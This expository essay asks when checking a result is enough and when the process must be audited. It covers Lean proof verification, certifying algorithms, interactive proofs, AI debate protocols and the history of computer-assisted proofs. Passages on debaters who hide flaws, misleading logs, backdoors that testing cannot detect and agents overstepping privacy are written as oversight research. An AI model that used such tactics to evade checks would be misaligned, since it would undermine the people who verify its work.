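# When checking the output suffices and when the process must be audited

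## Checking a result and auditing how it was made

People can judge others' work in two ways. An *output check* tests the finished result without using information about how it was made, as when a customer tries a newly cut key in the lock. A *process audit* examines how the result was made, through logs, data, code, reasoning, training or working methods. Restaurant inspectors do this when they check the fridge temperature and watch how cooks handle raw chicken, because tasting the food would tell them little about either.

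Whether to check a result or audit how it was made has become a practical question in overseeing artificial intelligence. In 2026, AI systems wrote mathematical proofs millions of lines long, and mathematicians accepted some of them on output checks alone. One of those accepted, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), ran to 17 million lines and passed every test in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Whether people can extend the same trust to software, experiments or the actions of AI agents depends on what a test of the result can reveal in each case.

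### Two claims and three questions

One multiplication is enough to settle the claim that 8051 = 83 × 97, no matter who found the factors or how. One person may have tried 23 primes in turn, another may have noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², and a third may have made a lucky guess.

Even a check this small has several parts. The *specification* is the exact statement of what the result must satisfy, here "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051". An order to a carpenter for an oak shelf 80 centimetres wide is also a specification. The *checker* is the program, test or person that decides whether the result meets the specification. For the shelf, the checker is the customer with a tape measure. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what people think it means. A shopper who weighs a bag of apples relies on the scale, whoever calibrated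 it and a correct reading of the dial, but not the greengrocer.

Some answers are hard to check unless they come with extra information. Suppose someone asks whether 8051 is prime and is told only "no". To confirm this, they would have to repeat the search for a factor. If the answer comes with the factor 83, they can confirm it with one division. The 83 is a *certificate*, extra information supplied with an answer to make it easy to confirm. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes programs that always supply one. Given an input *x*, the program returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and the user checks that *w* proves *y* correct for *x*. The user can rely on any answer that passes this check, even if the program that found it is full of bugs.

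The claim that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points can be specified nearly as exactly as an arithmetical claim: after twelve weeks, average systolic pressure is 5 millimetres of mercury lower in patients on the drug than in patients on a placebo. But a reader cannot verify the claim from the trial report alone. Redoing the sums may reveal a mistake, but the truth of the claim depends on patients the reader never sees. Two teams could publish identical tables even if one measured every patient and the other dropped those who did badly without reporting it. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs records of who entered the trial, who left and why, how the nurses took the readings, and whether the team chose its measure before or after seeing the data. A second trial would also test the claim, but it would cost about as much as the first.

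Whether an output check is enough for a given piece of work comes down to three questions.

1. Does the specification say what we want?
2. Is the checker sound? (A sound checker never passes a result that fails the specification.)
3. Does anything matter that the specification leaves out?

The first and third questions are easy to confuse. If the customer orders a shelf of 80 centimetres for an alcove of 78, the specification is wrong. If the shelf fits but the carpenter stole the oak, the specification was right as far as it went, but something outside it mattered. The answers for the factors of 8051 are yes, yes and, for nearly every purpose, no. The third answer would change for the much larger number behind a bank's encryption key. It would then matter whether a mathematician computed the factors or a burglar copied them from the bank's safe, and multiplying them gives the same result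 either way. The drug claim fails the second question because nobody has a sound checker that works from the report alone. The third question is also a problem, since a drug that lowers blood pressure can damage the kidneys.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has the strongest output check of any field. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking, using a program called a proof assistant. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013.

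The factoring claim takes two lines of Lean:

```
theorem factors_of_8051 : 83 * 97 = 8051 :=
  rfl
```

The first line is the *statement*, which consists of the theorem's name, a colon, and the claim. The second line is the *proof*. The word `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

The proof then goes to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. In Lean's logic, every statement is a "type", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel computes the proof's actual type and compares it with the type the author declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own kernel, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a supposed proof of a theorem is one. Here the kernel has to establish that the two sides of the equation are equal. It multiplies 83 by 97, gets 8051, which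 matches the other side, and accepts the proof. If the author had typed 8052, the two sides would differ and Lean would report an error.

The kernel checks proofs of research theorems in the same way, though mathematicians rarely write its language by hand. They write *tactics*, short commands that tell Lean, for example, to argue by induction or simplify an expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean then parses the text, expands abbreviations, runs the tactics and translates everything into a much simpler core language, and the kernel checks the result. A tactic can be arbitrarily complicated, and even faulty, because it only proposes a proof for the kernel to check. Designers of proof assistants call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. The manual of Rocq, an older system formerly named Coq, explains it as keeping the trusted code small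 and well delimited inside a program that may be far more complex. The check also doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof, because the kernel receives it in the same form.

*Axioms* are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathematicians working in Lean normally use three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing a member from any nonempty collection, and the third makes objects that count as equivalent equal once they are grouped together. An author can add further axioms, but a theorem that uses them is only as reliable as those axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list is empty for the factoring theorem. If an author has left a gap in a proof and marked it with the placeholder `sorry`, the gap appears in the list as an axiom.

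*Mathlib*, the library on which most Lean proofs build, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, by Hales's count, from more than 700 contributors. An author can cite one of its theorems, such as a standard inequality, instead of proving it again. Its definitions fix what the words in a statement mean, which the kernel cannot do. Lean's home page has a small example that defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number greater than 1 divides, then proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor. If the first "greater than 1" were deleted from the definition, 1 would become a prime. The theorem would read exactly as before, but the kernel would accept a trivial proof of it, because 1 divides everything. Human experts review Mathlib's definitions for this reason. The kernel settles the second of the three questions but not the first.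 Lean's developers state in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

How much checking a proof needs depends on how much the user knows about its author. Lean's developers consider the blue tick marks in its editor sufficient between colleagues. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with "malicious" ones, meaning proofs that may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. For these they recommend a tool called `comparator`, which does not require the user to know how the proof was made. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where hostile code cannot do harm, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through one or more kernels and confirms that the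 theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

Even then, according to the Lean Language Reference, a user must trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the `comparator` tool and its sandbox work, that no bug is common to all the kernels in use, and that a human has read the statement correctly. Programmers can make a shared bug less likely by writing more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four kernels besides the official one since October 2026, so a user can check a proof with all five, and a false proof would have to pass every one.

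### More work than people can read

For decades formal proof was too slow to matter much outside a small community. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. *Autoformalisation*, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, has made formal proofs much faster to produce and much longer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take five months. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion.

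Mathematics written in ordinary prose is accumulating too. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a single OpenAI release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

More readers would not solve all of this, because some of the work is hard to follow at any speed. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that nobody had understood the Riemann hypothesis proof two days after its release. The problem extends beyond proofs. Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recounts a discussion among AI researchers in one laboratory. One had observed that models write faster than people can read, so people skim and trust. Another had met students who were sure they had found something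 with an AI's help but could not explain why.

### Checkable outputs or a visible process

Miranda's response is to base oversight on outputs that a machine can check. A person reads the statement, definitions and assumptions, which are short, and the kernel checks the long proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the person has to verify only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) makes the same case for software, arguing that once the statement is right, the proof's contents don't matter as long as it exists. Langley allows two practical exceptions, since programmers must be able to repair proofs when the code changes, and very complicated proofs can exhaust a computer's memory. The human share of the work also looks manageable. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026), a mathematician who says he was probably the worst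 student in his Lean class, reports that about 10 hours of teaching were enough for him to check with confidence that an AI had formalised his papers correctly.

Other people want to see the process for reasons that remain even after the result passes a check. A proof that nobody understands establishes its theorem but teaches nothing. Taylor, despite his enthusiasm, holds that formalising by hand gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces the author to look for the best way to state and prove it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's skill at proving theorems but are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They expect that doing this badly would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources. They are writing about building mathematical libraries, not supervising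 AI systems, but their point applies to both, because a library can pass the kernel line by line and still be a poor basis for further work. The case for looking at the process is stronger outside mathematics, where the answer to the third question is seldom "no". For example, an AI agent that books a flight at the right price may have read private mail to do it.

Checking an output requires a statement that captures the aim and a checker that can access the facts. Miranda takes an extreme view of the first requirement, suspecting that most of what people care about, including love, has a structure that mathematics could express. Even if that is true, the second requirement may not be met. The drug claim, "5 millimetres lower on average", is already a mathematical statement, but no computation on the report can determine whether it is true. Outside mathematics and parts of computing, often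 no checker can access the facts.

Process audits have their own weakness, because an audit is also a check that depends on a specification and a trusted base. Logs can be incomplete, and a system that can produce a misleading result may also be able to produce a misleading log. Someone who distrusts 13 million lines of proof would have more to read, probably much more, if they audited the 11 days of machine work that produced the proof, and no kernel exists that could check that work for them.

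## What theory says can be checked without trusting the maker

A single division by 83 shows that 8051 is not prime, though finding the 83 may take a long search. Computer scientists have spent decades working out how far this advantage of checking over searching extends. They ask what a person with little computing power can safely accept from someone who has far more and may be lying.

### Answers that carry their own proof

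The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly. The program must accept at least one short certificate when the answer is yes, and none when it is no. The certificate's length and the program's running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

Suppose a delivery firm asks whether a van can visit 50 towns and return home within 2,000 kilometres. A route that does this is a certificate for "yes", because anyone can check it by adding up the distances. No known kind of certificate for "no" is always short. Without one it can check, the firm has to repeat the search or trust whoever reports that no such route exists. Programs that solve large logical puzzles do supply certificates for "no", but some are enormous.

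Other problems have short certificates for both answers. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they have quarrelled with. A seating plan proves that this is possible, and a ring of quarrels among an odd number of people proves that it is impossible. For example, Ann may have quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, which two tables don't allow when the ring is odd. Every impossible party contains such a ring, but the host doesn't need to know this theorem to check that a particular ring rules out a seating plan.

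The certificate can also be a pair of numbers. If a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, it can also supply the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. The user only has to confirm the equation and check that 18 divides both 252 and 198.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and they trace their interest in them to a bug in a software library called LEDA. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Its method was well known to be correct, but two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the project, a drawing without crossings of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. They took some days to find the mistake, then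 changed the program to supply a layout with every "yes" and a forbidden pattern of connections with every "no". The program that checks this evidence can have bugs too, but a checker is usually much shorter than the program it checks. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had formally verified several of LEDA's checkers.

McConnell and colleagues know of no certificate for some problems, such as finding a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits it in two. For sorting, a checker must confirm both that the output is in order and that no item is missing. Order is easy to check, but a program that always returned "1, 2, 3" would pass that test. The fastest general way to check that nothing is missing is to sort the list again. McConnell and colleagues suggest reading the program instead.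 If it moves items only by swapping two of them, it can't lose any, so only the order has to be checked in the output.

### A check that uses coin flips

A checker who accepts a tiny risk of error can do without a certificate in some cases. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B:

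```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 2  0 |    C = |  4  4 |
    | 3  4 |        | 1  2 |        | 10  9 |
```

The true product has an 8 in the bottom right corner where C has a 9. Freivalds' test can detect this error without computing the product. The checker picks a random vector x of 0s and 1s, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and compares them. If C is correct, they always agree.

For x = (1,1), Bx is (2,3) and A(Bx) is (8,18), but Cx is (8,19), so the checker rejects C. For x = (1,0), both calculations give (4,10) and the checker misses the error, because the column of C that contains it is multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible vectors, (1,1) and (0,1), expose the error.

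For matrices of any size, at least half of the vectors expose any given error. To see why, let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dx is 0. The entry in row i equals r + d·xⱼ, where r is the sum of the terms from the other columns. With the other coordinates of x fixed, this entry is r if xⱼ is 0 and r + d if xⱼ is 1. Since d is not 0, these can't both be 0. At least one value of xⱼ therefore exposes the error, and a coin flip picks such a value with probability at least 1/2. The chance that k independent vectors all miss the error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which for 20 vectors is less than one in a million.

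Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take 60 million.

The bound also holds against an enemy who designs C to pass, because the only randomness in the calculation is the checker's coin flips. But the enemy must not know the flips in advance. Anyone who knew that the checker would use (1,0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

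### Questioning a stronger party

In an *interactive proof*, the checker (the verifier) can also question the party making the claim (the prover). For example, a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a friend tells her they differ. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the balls differ, her friend is right every time, but if they are identical he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the balls differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

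In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the problems whose answers can be checked through interactive proofs are exactly those in the class PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full winning strategy needs a reply to every possible move and may be far too long to write down, but a verifier with an ordinary computer can still become convinced that one exists by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power.

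The method turns the computation into polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the prover makes a false claim about such a polynomial and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a trillion, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in ten billion. The protocol repeats this step, reducing each claim to a simpler one, until the verifier can do the last calculation alone.

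A verifier can check a *probabilistically checkable proof* by reading only a small part of it. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can rewrite the certificate for any NP problem in a longer form, of which the verifier reads only three randomly chosen bits. This works because the rewriting spreads every error through the whole text. If the claim is false, the check detects this with some fixed probability, and the verifier can repeat it to bring that probability as close to 1 as needed.

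Both theorems need an exact mathematical description of what the verifier wants to check. A contract has no such description, because whether a clause is clear depends on what people think of it, and nobody can write human judgement as a polynomial. Theorists represent the person as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false once the computation can consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain intuitively why no other method works in every case. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to ask every question again.

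### Debate before a human judge

A second prover who argues the other side gets around this obstacle. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person with limited time decides who won. They proved that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle every problem in PSPACE before such a judge, with or without an oracle. Real AI systems have limited power, so the theorem left open whether an honest one could successfully argue its side.

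Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras closed part of this gap. In their protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. The other, Bob, points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. Bob can find a wrong step, if there is one, by redoing the work. The theorem covers any computation of T steps, some of which may be questions to a human. The honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge asks people only a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The judge must be able to question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

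A further theorem allows for disagreement among human raters. Alice might state that three quarters of raters would find a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to her figure. This method needs few human judgements only if small shifts in the raters' opinions cause small shifts in the final answer. If the answer can move K times as far as the opinions do, the number of judgements needed grows with K². The paper also reports a Lean proof of a version of this theorem, and it advises readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean version.

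All of this assumes that a person could check the whole written argument, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are right.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge needs to read only log₂ m + 3 bits to decide a debate about a computation with m elementary logic operations. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation that one debater disputes, one for its result and two for its inputs.

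### Arguments that hide their flaw

Alice can't always write out every step, because some arguments are too long even for a machine. In a recursive debate, she splits her claim into subclaims, Bob disputes one of them, she splits that one, and they continue until the judge can decide a small question directly. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this, which she called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each contains none. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of the subclaims is false. But he would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows how to do that in reasonable time for a number of this size.

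*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob give a probability for each subclaim instead of picking a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns points only if she gets the direction right. If she has hidden one flaw among ten subclaims and cannot find it herself, Bob can give each subclaim a one in ten chance of being flawed. Alice then has no good way to exploit his uncertainty, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

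Their theorem assumes that the debaters' training has reached an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. Alice then answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that two conditions rarely fail. She must be able to answer all the subclaims herself, and her arguments must be *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Each condition may fail on at most a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how strongly errors can grow at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a guarantee of 95% correct answers allows each condition to fail on only one question in 25,600. An earlier preprint had defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, and three of the present authors found and repaired the mistake.

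*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, with a stronger guarantee. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random, without knowing where the errors are. If Alice had reported only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it would be one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to a few errors, and if he is right, Alice loses.

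Here ρ is roughly one divided by Bob's worst-case chance of hitting an error, so it is about 4 when Alice has 66 papers and 50 when she has 50. Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions would miss a false claim less than 1% of the time. Checking everything at 99 papers per level would take 970,299 human judgements. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, while the 2025 theorem holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, so no such protocol can do much better.

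One false step ruins an ordinary mathematical proof, so ρ is as large as it can be. For a proof of a thousand steps, ρ is 1,000 and spot checks are nearly useless. Lean's kernel avoids the problem by checking every step, which is possible because no step needs human judgement. It cannot check a review of medical studies, but the review's conclusion can hold even if a few of the studies are bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of using Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

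Chen and colleagues doubt that two debaters will in practice have equal ability and the right incentives, or that one of them will be truthful. They show that the opponent can be unnecessary if the result is stable, meaning that errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change it. In one of their protocols, the prover records all the oracle's answers and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes later changes detectable. The verifier then checks a random sample of the recorded answers against the oracle. If errors in 1% of the answers would not change the result, a prover with a false result must have falsified more than 1%, and 200 random checks would miss every falsified answer less than 14% of the time.

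A debate can reach the right verdict and still do harm through what the arguments reveal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can stay honest and follow the rules while passing on information they should not. A debater may instead want to protect its own information, such as a trade secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) contains an impossibility result about winning a debate while hiding the certificate from the opponent and the judge.

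### Checking a program once and for all

The methods so far check one answer at a time. Checking a program once and trusting everything it does afterwards would be more convenient, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general way to do this. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as doubling every number received. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, even with the complete source code.

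Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program doubles every number it receives. For any program P, someone could write a program Q that runs P first and then doubles its own input. If P never finishes, Q never produces an output, so Q doubles every number only if P finishes. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

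An auditor who reads the code faces the same limit, but the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A programmer can deliver a doubling program with a formal proof that it doubles, and the kernel can check the proof. The maker then does the hard work, as with the factor 83.

Where there is no proof, people run tests. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is thus about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of three failures per thousand uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

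Freivalds' test needs only 20 trials for similar odds because a wrong matrix product fails on at least half of all vectors, while a faulty program may fail on one input in a billion. The 3/n bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, so a thousand questions in English are weak evidence of how a system will answer in Turkish. A dishonest maker can plant a fault that only a secret phrase triggers, and cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

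### Work without a specification

Much of what people ask for has no written specification. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Its instructions probably won't forbid calculating hundreds of statistics for different groups and then reporting the most surprising one, though any supervisor would object. Debate can take such unwritten rules into account by asking a person, but that person can make mistakes. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open what happens when the oracle, which stands for the person's judgment, is wrong on some of the questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that the verifier cannot even describe as a computation. No theorem can settle which realistic tasks are stable enough for their method, and they call for experiments to find out.

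Debate also cannot supply facts that a report leaves out, which was the problem with the drug trial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate their protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Human raters judge whether a disputed study has a clear flaw. Alice, Bob and the raters all read the same published report, so they can follow every rule and still accept a study that left out the students who did badly.

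## How computer proofs won acceptance, 1976 to 2017

Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians had to deal with ones that nobody could read. In a passage quoted in *Two articles on formal computer proof* (2005), the mathematician E. B. Davies observes that in 1875 an able mathematician could absorb the proof of every known theorem within a few weeks. By 1975 nobody could, although at least one person still fully understood each proof. In 1976 a computer did part of the proof of the four-colour theorem, and nobody has ever followed that part step by step.

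Mathematicians came to accept this proof and several others like it. At first they could check such a proof only by studying the program, rerunning it, or writing their own. By 2017 they could also use a small general-purpose program to check every step.

### Four colours, 1976

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Wilson traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof short enough for anyone to read. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

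Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a correct proof in July 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then drew up a list of *configurations*, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. The list is *unavoidable*, meaning that the smallest five-colour map must contain at least one configuration from it. Each configuration is also *reducible*, which means roughly that any four-colouring of the rest of a map extends to the configuration, if necessary after swapping some colours. Without the configuration, the smallest five-colour map needs only four colours, and that colouring extends to the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

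To prove that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use a bookkeeping method called *discharging*. They need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. They give each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges across the map add up to 12.

Suppose that a map has no country with fewer than five sides, no two adjacent pentagons and no pentagon next to a hexagon. Let each pentagon give a fifth of its charge to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. Pentagons and hexagons then have a charge of 0. A larger country with k sides borders at most k/2 pentagons, because no two of them touch, so it receives at most k/10. That is less than the k − 6 it would need to reach 0. No country now has a positive charge, but the transfers leave the total at 12,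 so no such map exists. Paul Wernicke proved this in 1904.

Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge, and they worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The computer spent about 1,200 hours testing some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. A simple one, the Birkhoff diamond, consists of four pentagons inside a ring of six countries. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after some colour swaps. A ring of 14 countries, the largest in the proof, has 199,291 such colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would have needed about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

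They had reason to be careful about reducibility. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had found that the four colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible in a certain way. Heinrich Heesch, who had developed much of the method, had it on his list of configurations that were reducible in that way. Shimamoto asked for a new test anyway, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the list was wrong about this configuration.

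Appel's and Haken's families helped with much of the checking in 1976. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped go through the configurations. Appel's daughter Laurel read 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. This reassured Haken, because they could nearly always replace a faulty configuration with others. He and Appel felt that they had thousands of proofs rather than one, though someone still had to find each fault before it could be repaired.

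Appel and Haken wanted strict referees and helped the journal choose them. Frank Allaire, who was close to finishing his own proof and had better methods for testing reducibility, refereed the computer part. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through it with him step by step. The paper appeared in December 1977 with 450 pages of further material on microfiche.

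Many mathematicians were unhappy with Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four color theorem. Some hoped the printouts contained an error, and others complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. Celebratio Mathematica records the objection that the proof amounted to "the computer says", and the question of how accepting it differed from believing a theorem because the great mathematician John von Neumann said so. One department head would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students.

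In the early 1980s, rumours spread of a serious error in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. They probably originated with Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, who had found a mistake in the discharging part that took Haken two weeks to correct. Schmidt had only a year for his master's thesis and checked about 40% of that part. In 1998, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that he knew of no more thorough check. Appel and Haken admitted in 1986 that "few mathematicians" had read their papers "in any detail". Their 1989 book corrected all the known errors.

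### A proof that others could run again

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof. They gave up after a week and spent a year on one of their own, which they published in 1997. Wilson reports that they were more concerned about the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand and nobody had independently checked in full, than about the use of a computer.

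Their proof follows the same plan with 633 configurations instead of 1,482, and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. They also used a computer for the discharging, and wrote that part out in about 13,000 lines of a formal language so that it could be checked. A person could read any line, though Thomas concedes that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to verify them all by hand.

Anyone could download the programs and run them in a few hours. But running a program again repeats its mistakes, so new programs were better evidence. One of Thomas's students, Tom Fowler, verified the reducibility part. Another, Christopher Carl Heckman, rewrote the discharging part in a different programming language. In Slovenia, Gašper Fijavž wrote programs that confirmed both parts. The team could also compare some of their numbers for reducibility with others' earlier results.

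Thomas notes that readers still had to trust that the compiler had translated the programs correctly and that the hardware had worked. He thought a person checking as many cases was far more likely to make a mistake than different machines and compilers were to all produce the same wrong result. This is a good argument against machine error, but it does little to rule out a mistake in the reasoning that all the programs share.

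### A search that found nothing

A *projective plane* consists of points and lines such that any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points, and the plane has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines. Mathematicians know planes for every order that is a prime or a power of a prime, and for no other order. They had ruled out order 6 by theory, which left 10 as the first open case. A plane of order 10 would be like a pack of 111 cards, each showing 11 of 111 pictures, in which any two cards share exactly one picture.

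In 1989 Lam, Thiel and Swiercz reported that no projective plane of order 10 exists. Bright, Cheung and colleagues describe the search in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020). One can write such a plane as a table of 0s and 1s, with 111 rows for the lines and 111 columns for the points. Earlier theory had shown that the table must contain one of three patterns, and earlier searches had excluded two of them. The third pattern leaves 66 possibilities for one corner of the table. Lam and his colleagues eliminated 21 by argument. For the other 45, the computer found 639,624 essentially different ways to fill in the next block, none of which could be extended to a full table. According to Science News, the program ran for about 3,000 hours over two years on a Cray supercomputer, whenever the machine was idle.

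If the search had found a plane, anyone could have checked its table, but it found none, so sceptics could examine only the program and the machine. A Cray of this type reportedly changed a bit of its memory at random about once in a thousand hours. Two or three such errors were therefore likely during the search, and one could have deleted a whole branch of the search undetected. The team discovered one hardware error by chance. They had compared two different programs on selected cases, but Lam still regarded the outcome as closer to an experimental result than to a definitive proof, and many mathematicians waited for confirmation.

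It seemed to come in 2011, when a master's student named Roy repeated the search with new code and found no plane either.

### Referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduced the problem to about 5,000 arrangements of neighbouring spheres. A computer had to prove a bound on a formula with many variables for each one, which meant solving about 100,000 optimisation problems in total. Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs, data and results.

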